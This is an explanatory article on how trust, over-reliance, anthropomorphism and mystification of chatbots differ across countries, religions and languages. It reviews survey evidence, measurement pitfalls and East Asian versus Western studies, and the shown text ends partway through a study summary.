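# Cross-cultural differences in over-trust and mystification of conversational AI

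## What over-trust and mystification mean, and why culture might matter

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce a fitting reply to what a user types. People use chatbots to draft letters and fix code, but they also ask them whether a lump is dangerous, whether to leave a marriage, and what God wants of them. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, cites a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026.

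Some users believe chatbots more than they should, which is over-trust. Some go further and treat the program as an oracle or a spirit, which is mystification. It is hard to tell whether either is more common in some countries, faiths or languages than in others, mainly because most studies measure how much people trust a chatbot but not how much trust it deserves.

### Trust, reliance and over-trust

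Much of the vocabulary comes from older research on autopilots, ships and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that a machine or someone else will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behavior. In this account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail to follow from the one before. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out. An immigrant who has an official letter in a language they cannot read, and nobody to ask, may have to rely on a chatbot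 in this way.

For research on chatbots, trust is a person's stated or shown willingness to depend on the system, and reliance is acting on its answer without checking it. Over-trust, or over-reliance, is trust or reliance greater than the system's accuracy or competence on the task warrants. Lee and See's examples include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. One of its examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a model had made up.

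Over-trust depends on both the person and the system, so nobody can judge it from the person alone. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One user accepts 70 of its answers and takes the opposite answer on the other 30. A second user accepts all 100 and so ends up with 20 wrong answers. If both rated their trust on a scale, the second user would probably give the higher number.

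The first user's result depends on which 70 answers they accepted. If all 70 were correct, the user rejected all 20 of the chatbot's errors, along with 10 correct answers, and finishes with 90 right. If the 70 included all 20 errors, the user rejected 30 correct answers and finishes with 50 right. The acceptance rate is 70% in both cases, but over-reliance is zero in the first and total in the second. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a 2022 paper, shows that unless a user accepts everything or nothing, any given acceptance rate is compatible with a range of final accuracies. A trust score is an even less direct measure of over-reliance, since it doesn't record what the user accepted.

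If the first user rejects answers at random, they will get about 62 right, while the second user, who accepts every answer, gets 80. Someone who cannot tell this chatbot's good answers from its bad ones does best by accepting them all, so doing that does not by itself show over-trust. Raees and Papangelis would still not call it appropriate reliance, because they reserve that term for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. That standard is hard to meet for a user with no second source to check against, and access to second sources varies greatly around the world.

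Two further complications affect how researchers count. Accepting an answer one already believed is hardly reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as a conditional probability, which for a person taking advice comes to

Pr(final choice = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer).

If the first user would have agreed with the chatbot on 60 of the 100 questions anyway, and accepts those 60 answers plus 10 of the other 40, the level of reliance is 25% (10 of 40), and the raw figure of 70% is badly misleading. The other complication is effort. Someone who looked an answer up in two other places and someone who never looked may both accept it, and *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) criticizes measures based only on outcomes for treating them the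 same.

If the same two users, with the same attitudes and habits, ask their questions in a language in which the chatbot gets only 60 of 100 right, the user who accepts every answer accepts 40 errors instead of 20. Comparing trust scores between two countries therefore cannot show which has more over-trust, because it could be the country where people report less trust, if the chatbot performs worse there.

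A survey item that asks whether people trust "AI" also can't show whether they trust it for some tasks and not others. Lee and See call the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function specificity, and distinguish it from calibration, the match between trust and capability. A user with high specificity might trust a chatbot to translate a recipe but not to set the dose of a child's medicine.

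### Seeming human, having authority, seeming divine

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or a mind, to something that is not human. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a recent paper on robots, distinguishes this inference, which the user makes, from humanlike design, meaning the voice, face or manner that a maker builds in. A lonely user can see a plain text box as a friend, while another user can feel no connection to a chatbot with a name and a chatty style.

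People can anthropomorphize a chatbot without trusting it, although writers on AI risk often assume that a chatbot which seems more human will also win more trust. A person may feel that a chatbot has moods and a personality, but distrust it because it seems like a flatterer. Trust without anthropomorphism is even more familiar, as when drivers follow a navigation system into unknown streets without supposing that it has feelings. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work in which justified trust in an AI system requires the user to see it as capable and as aligned with their goals. Seeming human does not by itself meet either condition.

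The standard account of when people anthropomorphize is the three-factor theory in *On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007). The first factor is knowledge. People learn a great deal about human beings early in life, starting with themselves, and they use this knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things that act, especially things that resemble a person in looks, voice or gestures. The second factor is the wish to understand and predict, called effectance motivation. Treating a puzzling machine as though it wants something is a way to guess what it will do next, so people should be most inclined to do this when the machine is unpredictable and the prediction matters. The third factor is the wish for company. People who lack a sense of connection to others should be more inclined to find a companion in an object.

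Chatbots engage all three factors about as fully as any machine has. They write in the first person, nobody can fully predict their replies, and they are available at any hour. The theory also allows for cultural differences, since communities may differ in what people know about machines, how unsettling they find uncertainty, and how isolated they are. But the theory explains only why people attribute human traits to machines, and linking this to trust requires a further argument.

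Perceived authority is the standing people give a chatbot to tell them what is true or what they should do. Zheng and colleagues measure it directly by asking how much people agree that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral advice. Ibrahim and colleagues trace part of it to style, because language models produce marks of expertise such as citations, tidy structure and an assured tone whether or not the content is right. People can see a chatbot as an authority without seeing it as a person, just as they can with an encyclopedia.

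Mystification is treating a chatbot as if its knowledge or nature were hidden, magical, prophetic or divine. It differs from perceived authority in where the user thinks the answers come from. Someone who follows a chatbot's medical advice because it has absorbed many textbooks may be over-trusting it, but they aren't mystifying it. A user who thinks a dead relative is speaking through the chatbot is mystifying it, whether or not they do what it says. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mystification comes easily to some people because chatbots can seem nearly all-knowing and nearly all-powerful, have no body, and are always there to listen in private and without judgment. These traits resemble those a believer might attribute to a deity.

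The arithmetic of the 100 questions is also hard to apply to mystification. Ibrahim and colleagues note that over-reliance is harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgments, where no benchmark for a correct answer exists. Questions about the will of God also lack such a benchmark. Some cases are still clear. A chatbot has no information about next week's lottery numbers or the date of a user's death, so any reliance on its answer is unwarranted. When a chatbot explains a passage of scripture, how much trust the explanation deserves is partly for the religious community concerned to decide.

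### What "culture" stands for in the research

Psychologists learned most of what they know about people from a narrow group. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, popularized the label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) for this group and criticized behavioral scientists for drawing conclusions about all humans from such samples. More than 90% of participants in experiments still come from the United States, Canada and a few countries of Western Europe, while the remaining 87% or so of the world's population supplies between 5 and 8%. Findings from WEIRD samples do not always hold elsewhere, even for something as basic as visual perception. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, is strongest among people in WEIRD societies, and researchers in the 1960s found that some foraging peoples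 did not experience it.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe the same skew in research on how people respond to humanlike AI. This is a practical problem for a product with users almost everywhere. If a company tests a warning message only on American volunteers, it won't know how users in Lagos or Jakarta will react to it. It is also a mistake to treat everyone outside the usual samples as a single group. Egypt, Japan and Brazil have little in common beyond their absence from most samples, and those who popularized the term "WEIRD" warned against using "non-WEIRD" as though it named a kind of society.

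"Culture" is also an ambiguous term, because studies use it for at least four things: nationality, religion, language and ethnic background. A woman born in Seoul who lives in Los Angeles, attends a Presbyterian church and writes to her chatbot in English could count as American, Korean, Christian or English-speaking, depending on the study, and each label suggests a different reason for her behavior. Countries can also share a language or have several. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues surveyed their Nigerian participants in English, as they did the Americans, and their Indian participants in Hindi, one of India's many languages. They also recorded religion and parents' origin separately from country, which many studies do not.

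Distinguishing the four matters because each needs its own comparison. A researcher can isolate religion by comparing more and less religious people within one country, as Zheng and colleagues do with samples of Americans who range from devout to atheist. Researchers can isolate language by showing bilingual people the same content in both of their languages. Simply comparing two countries changes all four at once, along with income, schooling and chatbot quality.

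### Rival explanations and what each predicts

Suppose a survey finds a real gap between two countries, not one produced by how people in each place tend to fill in rating scales. At least seven explanations could account for it. Several could be true together, but they make different predictions, so researchers can test them.

The best-known explanation is animist tradition. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues write that Japanese culture and religious traditions that attribute spirit to objects may leave people more open to seeing human traits in AI, while Western traditions often draw a stricter line between human and machine. If so, anthropomorphism should be higher where such traditions are strong and, within those countries, among the people who hold them. It should also extend beyond chatbots to robots, dolls and perhaps rivers. The explanation does little to account for trust, since people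 can believe that something has a spirit and still distrust it. In *Grounding principles for inferring agency*, ojalehto, Medin and García G. ask whether cultural differences of this sort come from applying one universal psychology of persons too widely, as many researchers suppose, or from a different theory of agency, built on relationships and communication. On the second view, a person might treat a chatbot as a partner in an exchange without crediting it with a human mind, and researchers who relied on a questionnaire about machine consciousness would misunderstand how that person sees it.

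Religious habits of mind are a separate matter, though people often confuse the two. The particular tradition matters less here than the practice of religion. Zheng and colleagues list several reasons to expect more religious people to be more open to a chatbot's advice than less religious people in the same country, particularly on moral questions. Believers are used to consulting clergy, scripture and one another on moral questions, and a chatbot is one more source to consult. Many believe that moral truths are objective, so the source of those truths may matter less to them. Many are also used to addressing a listener they cannot see. Religious teaching could have the opposite effect, and Zheng and colleagues cite warnings from the Vatican against putting artifacts in God's place.

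Deference to authority might explain some cultural differences in over-trust. People raised to accept the word of teachers, elders or officials might also accept what a chatbot says when it sounds like an expert. If this explanation is right, they should be just as accepting of a human expert who gives the same advice, and less accepting of a chatbot that sounds unsure or informal. A group that defers to the chatbot but argues with its doctors would count against this explanation.

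Low trust in local institutions would produce that last pattern. Where clinics are far away, courts take bribes or newspapers repeat the government line, a chatbot may look good by comparison. Reliance should then depend on people's experience of the relevant institution and vary by topic. Where the courts are corrupt, for example, people should rely on chatbots heavily for legal questions but no more than usual for cooking. Some of this might not be over-reliance, because a chatbot that is right 80% of the time is an improvement on an official who is right half the time.

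Low AI literacy, meaning little knowledge of how these systems work and where they fail, is the most ordinary of the possible explanations for differences between countries. It fits the three-factor theory well, since people who have no other way to understand a chatbot have more reason to think of it as human. If it is correct, these differences should shrink when researchers compare people with equal knowledge, and teaching people about chatbots should reduce over-trust wherever they live. But AI literacy tends to go with schooling, money and command of English, so a study that attributes over-trust to low AI literacy may be measuring the effect of one of those instead.

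Language conventions could lead speakers of different languages to rely on AI to different degrees even if they hold the same beliefs about it. Every language has epistemic markers, phrases such as "I think" or "definitely" that signal how sure a speaker is, and a literal translation may sound more or less certain than the original. If so, a bilingual person should rely on the same answer more in one language than in the other, and rewording it to convey the same certainty in both should remove the difference.

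Finally, the difference may lie in the chatbot. Models perform better in some languages than in others, and users who behave identically will over-rely more where the model makes more mistakes. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) defines the risk of over-reliance in a language as the rate at which people rely on confidently worded answers, multiplied by the rate at which the model is overconfident, meaning that it words wrong answers confidently. If speakers of two languages both rely on 60% of confidently worded answers, and the model's rate of overconfidence is 10% in one language and 30% in the other, the risks are 6% and 18%, even though a survey of the speakers would find no difference between the two groups.

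## Surveys of trust in AI across countries

Surveys cover more countries than any other kind of evidence about trust in AI, and they find large differences. People in Nigeria are about three times as likely as people in Finland to say they are willing to trust AI. These answers don't show whether people trust AI too much, and part of the gap may come from differences in who answers online surveys and how they use rating scales.

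### The gap between emerging and advanced economies

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a report for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey ran online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to an AI system, for example by relying on its output or giving it personal data, because one expects it to work well. Their main question was "How willing are you to trust AI?", with seven possible answers from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". They counted anyone who chose "somewhat willing" or higher as trusting AI.

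By that standard, 46% of respondents trust AI. The share is 57% in the 17 countries that the International Monetary Fund classes as emerging economies and 39% in the advanced economies. It is 79% in Nigeria, 76% in India and 68% in China, but 42% in the United Kingdom, 41% in the United States, 32% in Germany, 28% in Japan and 25% in Finland. Exceptions include Poland, an emerging economy with the same figure as the United States, and the advanced economies of Norway, Spain, Israel and Singapore, where more than half of respondents trust AI. China and Japan are 40 points apart, so it makes little sense to speak of an Asian level of trust.

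The survey's results don't fit well with the idea that people trust AI more where they know less about it. In emerging economies, 64% of respondents report at least moderate knowledge of AI, against 46% in advanced economies, and 50% have had some AI training, against 32%. People can overrate their own knowledge, but Gillespie and colleagues also tested whether respondents knew that social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants use AI, and those in emerging economies again scored higher (70% against 61%). However, this test did not measure whether people know when a virtual assistant is likely to be wrong, which is the knowledge that protects them from over-trust.

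Low trust in institutions doesn't explain the gap in any simple way either. In the researchers' statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was confidence in the organizations that develop and use it and in the laws that govern it. People in emerging economies had more confidence in technology companies and were more likely to think existing rules were adequate. But the survey didn't measure confidence in the institutions a chatbot might replace, so it couldn't identify people who trust Google but not their local clinic.

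In the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Gillespie attributes the higher trust in emerging economies to the greater relative benefits AI offers people there. A system that gives passable medical advice is worth more where doctors are scarce. In emerging economies, 82% of respondents say they have experienced or seen benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced economies. If those reports are accurate, some of the extra trust is deserved.

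Few surveys measure whether people check AI output. Gillespie and colleagues asked employees about this, and 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, while 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These answers are better evidence of over-reliance than ratings of trust because they describe behavior and its results.

In its 32-country *AI Monitor*, the polling company Ipsos (2026) found that 80% of its Indian respondents trust AI not to discriminate or show bias, and that 63% fully trust it to deliver without needing to verify the output. Ipsos presents the second figure as a sign of caution and says many Indian users apply their own judgment to what AI produces, but the 63% are the people who see no need to check. Whether they over-trust AI depends on what they use it for, which the question doesn't specify. Someone who asks only for birthday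 messages, for example, has little to verify. For the Indian sample, Ipsos interviewed 1,000 affluent consumers online. Researchers have separately interviewed Indian internet users who were ready to accept decisions made by AI, but neither group represents India's population as a whole.

### Do people trust chatbots more than politicians?

The surveys by Gillespie and Ipsos are about AI broadly, while the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asks about chatbots specifically in its *Global Dialogues*. For each round, it recruits about 1,000 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, for a 15-to-60-minute online discussion and survey. It ran seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in about 70 countries.

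In the fourth round of the Global Dialogues survey, which had 1,052 participants, 58% said they trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% said so of elected officials, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. AI for Humanity's newsletter article *Sigmund Droid* gives the same figures. The 58% is therefore the share who trust chatbots, and the comparison with elected officials comes from answers to two separate questions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports this widely repeated result as 58% of people trusting AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, as if participants had compared the two directly.

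The two statements are not equivalent. Since 58% of participants trusted their chatbot and only 28% trusted their representatives, between 30% and 58% must have trusted their chatbot but not their representatives. Others may have trusted both, or distrusted both, but to different degrees. The share who trust chatbots more could therefore be well below 58% or even above it, and it cannot be determined from the two totals.

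The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* also reports that only 37% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Many people evidently believe that a chatbot means well by them but would not want it to govern.

The share of people who trust chatbots varies between the project's publications, from 55% in the index to 50% in the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, which pools three rounds from March to August 2025. The ranking of chatbots against other sources of advice is more stable. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, respondents trust only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots, and they trust faith and community leaders less. The lower trust in faith leaders is relevant to chatbots'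 perceived authority, because believers might otherwise take some of the same questions to a priest or an imam. But the survey question is about good intentions, and a person can believe a chatbot has their interests at heart and still doubt its facts.

### Surveys about conscious chatbots

Researchers have also surveyed people about whether chatbots are conscious. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 adults in the United States about ChatGPT for their study *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*. The University of Waterloo reports that 67% thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, and that people who used it more were more likely to think so. Because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show whether using a chatbot persuades people that it has experiences or whether people who already suspect that it does enjoy using it more. "Some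 degree" would also include people who think ChatGPT is only very slightly conscious.

The Global Dialogues figure is much lower. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 36.3% of 1,023 participants had at some point felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Someone who felt that a chatbot had understood his grief would therefore say yes even if he had never thought about whether it was conscious. The project's summaries sometimes omit the part about emotions, as in the claim that a third of people "believe that their AI might be conscious", which is stronger than what participants agreed to.

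Colombatto and Fleming's 67% comes from asking people to judge what ChatGPT is capable of, while the Global Dialogues' 36% comes from asking people to remember a moment, so the gap doesn't show that Americans are unusually ready to see consciousness in chatbots. Only the Global Dialogues included participants from many countries. Agnew describes a sharp divide among them, with Arabic-speaking regions rejecting AI consciousness and Southern European regions open to it, but she gives no regional percentages. People who said no tended to rule out the possibility on principle, while people who said yes described something that had happened to them. Agnew suggests that cultural or religious worldviews may explain the rejections. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing more and less religious people in the same region.

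When Agnew's team asked participants what would convince them that an AI was conscious, 54.3% chose learning and adapting over time, and only 36.5% chose statements of empathy. Yet when participants described what had made an AI seem conscious to them, their answers included a change of tone and "when he says he understands human feelings". A chatbot's manner may influence people more than they expect, and a survey of their criteria alone would not show this.

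### Which AI, and which people

When a survey asks about "AI", some respondents will think of ChatGPT and others of facial recognition or a film. To address this, Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four descriptions. Trust was 44% for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, 45% for AI systems in general, 42% for AI in hiring and promotion, and 52% for AI that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment. The national figures combine all four, so Nigeria's 79% includes people who were asked about medical AI. Only about 250 people in each country answered about generative AI, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction.

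Results also differ when surveys name a product. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that an average of 29% of people in six countries trust ChatGPT and 18% trust Google's Gemini. Most other chatbots scored below 10%, mainly because few people had heard of them, so a low score does not necessarily indicate distrust.

Online panels also include only people who have internet access and have signed up to take surveys, and in poorer countries these people are an unusual group. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the Nigerian respondents in the Melbourne survey were disproportionately urban and more highly educated than Nigerians in general. Gillespie and colleagues report that the gap between emerging and advanced economies remains when they control for age and education. These controls help, but the survey still leaves out people who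 have never been online, and educated villagers may answer differently from educated residents of Lagos.

In the Melbourne survey, 80% of respondents in emerging economies use AI at least every few months, compared with 58% in advanced economies. In Stanford HAI's data on whole populations, however, adoption rises strongly with a country's income per person. The two patterns could both be correct if survey panel members in poorer countries use AI much more than their neighbors. In that case they probably also trust it more, because trust and use go together in the Melbourne data.

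The Global Dialogues have the same difficulty to a greater degree. The Collective Intelligence Project calls its participants a representative sample of the globe, but Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, who also works there, measured how closely they match the world's population. The index is

1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the share of the sample in a demographic group and qᵢ is that group's share of the population. If 80% of a sample and 60% of the population live in cities, each of the two groups is off by 0.2 and the index is 0.8. When Hadfield divided people by country, gender and age together, the Global Dialogues scored 0.34 on average, so about two-thirds of the sample would have to move to other groups to match the world. The best possible score with 1,000 people is about 0.79, because the scheme has 2,699 groups.

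Researchers can correct for such a mismatch by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but a few individuals then determine much of the result. Hadfield calculates that after this weighting, the 1,050 people in round four give only as much precision as a random sample of 233. This widens the margin of error for the finding that 58% trust their chatbot from about 3 points to about 6. Weighting cannot correct for groups that are missing from the sample entirely. When Hadfield weighted by country and by urban or rural residence, the average round was only as precise as a random sample of about 96 people, because so few rural residents take part in online surveys.

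Regional results are even less reliable. The Collective Intelligence Project reports 13% agreement in Central Asia and 88% in Central America on a question about how AI affects personal relationships. Central Asia has about 1% of the world's population, so a survey round of about 1,000 people that matched the world's population by region would include about ten Central Asians, and each person's answer would move the regional figure by about 10 percentage points.

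Surveys can do better than this by using probability sampling, in which people are selected by chance instead of volunteering for a panel. The Pew Research Center designs its international surveys this way, but its fieldwork typically takes four to eight weeks. The World Values Survey also uses probability sampling. In Hadfield's results, it covers fewer countries than the Global Dialogues and so matches the world less closely, with an average score of 0.195, but a typical wave has an effective sample size of 5,695 people after weighting.

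Even a perfect sample would describe countries, not individuals. If one Indian and one American were picked at random from the Melbourne survey, the chances would be about 45% that only the Indian was willing to trust AI, 45% that the two agreed, and 10% that only the American was willing. National averages can also point in the opposite direction from individual differences. In the same survey, poorer countries report more trust in AI, but people with higher incomes report more trust than people with lower incomes, which contradicts the inference that poverty makes people trust AI.

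### When a habit of agreeing looks like trust

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, perhaps out of politeness or haste. Others tend to choose the ends of a rating scale, or to avoid them. Psychologists call these habits response styles. If they are more common in one country than in another, survey results can show a difference in attitudes that does not exist.

Imagine two countries in which exactly 39% of people are willing to trust AI. A survey asks, "Are you willing to trust AI?", and people can answer yes or no. In the first country everyone answers sincerely, so the survey finds 39%. In the second, 30% of people say yes to any question, whatever they think, and the other 70% answer sincerely. The survey then finds

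30% + (70% × 39%) = 57%.

The Melbourne survey's figures for advanced and emerging economies differ by 18 points. A moderate habit of agreeing among respondents could create this whole gap even if the two populations had identical attitudes.

A second question that reverses the first would reveal the problem. If the survey also asks, "Are you unwilling to trust AI?", 61% say yes in the first country and 30% + (70% × 61%) = 73% say yes in the second. In the second country, the yes answers to the two questions add up to 130% because 30% of respondents said yes to both. Removing those respondents from the sample brings the trust figure back to 39%.

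The Melbourne survey also measured worry about AI, which serves as something like a reversed question. If people in emerging economies simply gave more positive answers to everything, they should report more worry as well as more trust. They report less worry, with 56% at least moderately worried, against 64% in advanced economies. If 30% of them said yes to everything, only about 37% of the others would be worried, and the true gap in worry would be 27 points instead of 8. A habit of agreeing strong enough to explain the difference in trust would therefore imply a bigger difference in worry, so if no other response habit affects the answers, the two groups of countries must differ in their attitudes.

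The argument doesn't rule out every response style. People who want to seem modern, or who think the researchers hope for enthusiasm, might exaggerate their trust and play down their worry. The Melbourne researchers also count "neither willing nor unwilling" as a lack of trust, and 19% of all respondents chose it. If Japanese respondents choose the midpoint more often than Indians with the same views, some of the gap between 28% and 76% reflects how people answer surveys. In the Ipsos survey, nearly 80% of Indian respondents were excited about AI and 63% were anxious about it. They may well have mixed feelings, but a habit of agreeing with most statements would produce the same result.

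Response styles are one way for a questionnaire to lose measurement invariance, the property of measuring the same thing in the same way in each group. A simple model shows what this requires. A person's expected answer to a survey item is

τ + λ × trust,

where λ is how strongly the item reflects the person's underlying trust and τ is the level at which answers start. Suppose λ is 0.8 in both of two countries, but τ is 0.5 in one and 1.3 in the other. Two people whose trust is 5 will then give average answers of 4.5 and 5.3, and the second country will look more trusting.

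Researchers test for invariance in stages. They check whether the same items go together in each country, then whether each item has the same loading (λ), and then the same intercept (τ). They test each equality by checking whether imposing it makes the model fit the answers noticeably worse. If the loadings are equal, researchers can test whether trust is associated with use in both countries, but they can rank the countries by average trust only if the intercepts are equal too. The test needs several questions about the same attitude, so researchers cannot run it on a single item, such as whether a person trusts a chatbot to act in their best interests.

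Comparisons over time within one country are more reliable than comparisons between countries, because the way people in a country tend to answer surveys is unlikely to change much in two years. Gillespie and colleagues asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in 2022 and 2024, using the same method but different respondents. The average share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. It fell from 67% to 53% in Brazil and from 43% to 21% in Japan. The fall in Japan is therefore stronger evidence of a real difference in trust than the gap between Japan and Nigeria. The researchers suggest that people had learned more about AI's limits by using it, which would mean that some of the trust in 2022 was excessive.

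### Whether "trust" and "conscious" translate

Gillespie and colleagues had one translator put the questions into each language and another translate them back into English. This procedure, called back-translation, catches outright errors but can miss changes in a word's associations. English speakers use "trust" both for relying on a bridge and for confiding in a friend. Chinese has *xiangxin*, which is closer to believing that something is true, and *xinren*, which is closer to placing confidence in someone. A translator could reasonably turn either into "trust" in English, but a respondent might believe a chatbot's answer about train times without wanting to confide in it.

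"Conscious" is harder to translate. The French *conscience*, the Spanish *conciencia* and the Italian *coscienza* can mean either awareness or moral conscience, and the Spanish adjective *consciente* often just means "aware". A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier message might seem aware in that everyday sense. Some of the openness that Agnew found in Southern Europe could come from this milder meaning, although nobody appears to have tested this. The Global Dialogues used only seven languages for participants from 68 countries, according to Tech and Social Cohesion, so many people must have answered in a language other than their first.

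Researchers in ten countries have asked people to rate how human a chatbot seemed after a live conversation. These ratings have the same problem, because "human" can suggest warmth in one language and fallibility in another. Researchers could partly avoid this by asking about actions. "Would you take a medicine because a chatbot recommended it, without asking anyone else?" is easier to translate than a question about trust. They could also compare the answers in each language with how often chatbots recommend the right medicine in that language.

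## Comparisons of East Asian and Western attitudes to chatbots

Researchers studying why cultures respond differently to chatbots have mostly compared China, Japan or South Korea with the United States or Germany. They measure both attitudes and their possible causes, such as belief in spirits and readiness to see a mind in a machine. East Asian participants, especially Chinese ones, are often warmer toward chatbots, but the evidence that animism is the reason is much weaker.

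### The animism explanation

In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) trace the difference to religious history. In their account, early societies in both East and West believed spirits animated the natural world, but their beliefs diverged over about 3,000 years. Shinto, Japan's native religion, still teaches that *kami*, or divine spirits, live in seas, mountains and flowers. Some Buddhists hold that even mountains and rivers can attain Buddhahood. Japanese folklore has tools that come alive when they grow old, and Chinese folk religion has gods of the kitchen and the soil. Medieval Christians instead ranked everything in a great chain of being, from rocks up through plants, animals, humans and angels to God.

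On this account, people raised among the Asian traditions readily accept a machine as company, while people raised among the Western ones see it as an outsider and, if it is intelligent, as a threat to human uniqueness. Neither group has to believe in the religion today for this to hold. Yam and colleagues compare this to research in China, where people from rice-growing and wheat-growing regions still tend to think differently.

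Shinto is a Japanese religion and South Korea has a large Christian population, so the simplest version of the explanation predicts the strongest effects in Japan.

The usual illustration is the funerals for AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. After Sony stopped repairing the dogs in 2014, a Buddhist temple near Tokyo began holding services for those beyond repair. Priests chanted sutras in front of rows of the dogs, and technicians then removed the usable parts to repair others.

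By 2018 the temple had held services for about 800 AIBO robot dogs, out of roughly 150,000 that Sony had sold worldwide. Only a small minority of AIBO owners sent their dogs, and AIBO owners were already unusually keen on robots. The services also don't show what those owners believed. Japanese temples and shrines hold similar rites for worn-out sewing needles and old dolls, and a person might attend out of affection, gratitude or habit. More than 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices, but practice in Japan is a weak indicator of belief. Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, found a correlation of only 0.15 between supernatural beliefs and visits to religious places among Japanese participants, against 0.43 among Americans.

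A practice must also be rarer elsewhere to support a claim about national differences. In 2015 the American company Boston Dynamics released a video of its staff kicking a robot dog to show how well it kept its balance. Some viewers condemned the kicks as cruel, but few people would attribute that reaction to animism.

The main rival explanation is exposure to robots. Japanese children grow up with friendly fictional robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon, while Hollywood's *The Terminator* portrays robots as a threat. East Asia also has more robots, and people may come to like what they often see. Yam and colleagues consider both explanations plausible but acknowledge that most of their proposed mechanisms remain untested.

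### Early tests with robots

The belief that Japanese people love robots is older than modern chatbots, and the early evidence for it was mixed. Yam and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which Chinese and Korean participants liked and trusted social robots more than Germans did, and a 2009 study in which Spanish parents were more negative about robot teachers than Korean or Japanese parents. But Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that Americans had more positive attitudes toward robots than Japanese people did. They suggested that the Japanese participants had seen enough real robots to know what robots couldn't do.

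Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university in 2009. They used direct questions and implicit measures, which infer associations from how quickly people sort words or pictures. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, yet both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots and linked weapons more strongly with robots. In 2014 another team found that Japanese and European participants had similar attitudes to robots and feared them about equally. Many of these studies were too small to detect moderate differences reliably, so both their positive and negative results are weak evidence.

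### Two studies of imagined conversations

*East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) summarizes two studies in which Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine compared attitudes to chatbots among a total of 1,659 participants. The first study, at a Canadian university, compared 419 students of East Asian descent with 256 of European descent. The students rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, with a stranger and with a chatbot.

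The students then all read the same short text exchange. The researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that one of the parties was a chatbot, and told the others that both were people. All the students read that one person in the exchange had felt emotionally connected to the other party and could imagine a lasting friendship. They rated how much they approved of the interaction and how unnerved they felt.

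The table shows how strongly each group favored humans over chatbots. The figures are Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

| Comparison | East Asian descent | European descent |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy talking to a friend more than a chatbot | 1.60 | 2.85 |
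| Would enjoy talking to a stranger more than a chatbot | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Approved more of bonding with a human than a chatbot | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Felt more unnerved by bonding with a chatbot than a human | 0.62 | 0.99 |

Both groups favored humans on every measure, but the students of East Asian descent did so less strongly. Among them, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot somewhat more than those born in Canada (d = 0.25), which suggests that upbringing has some influence.

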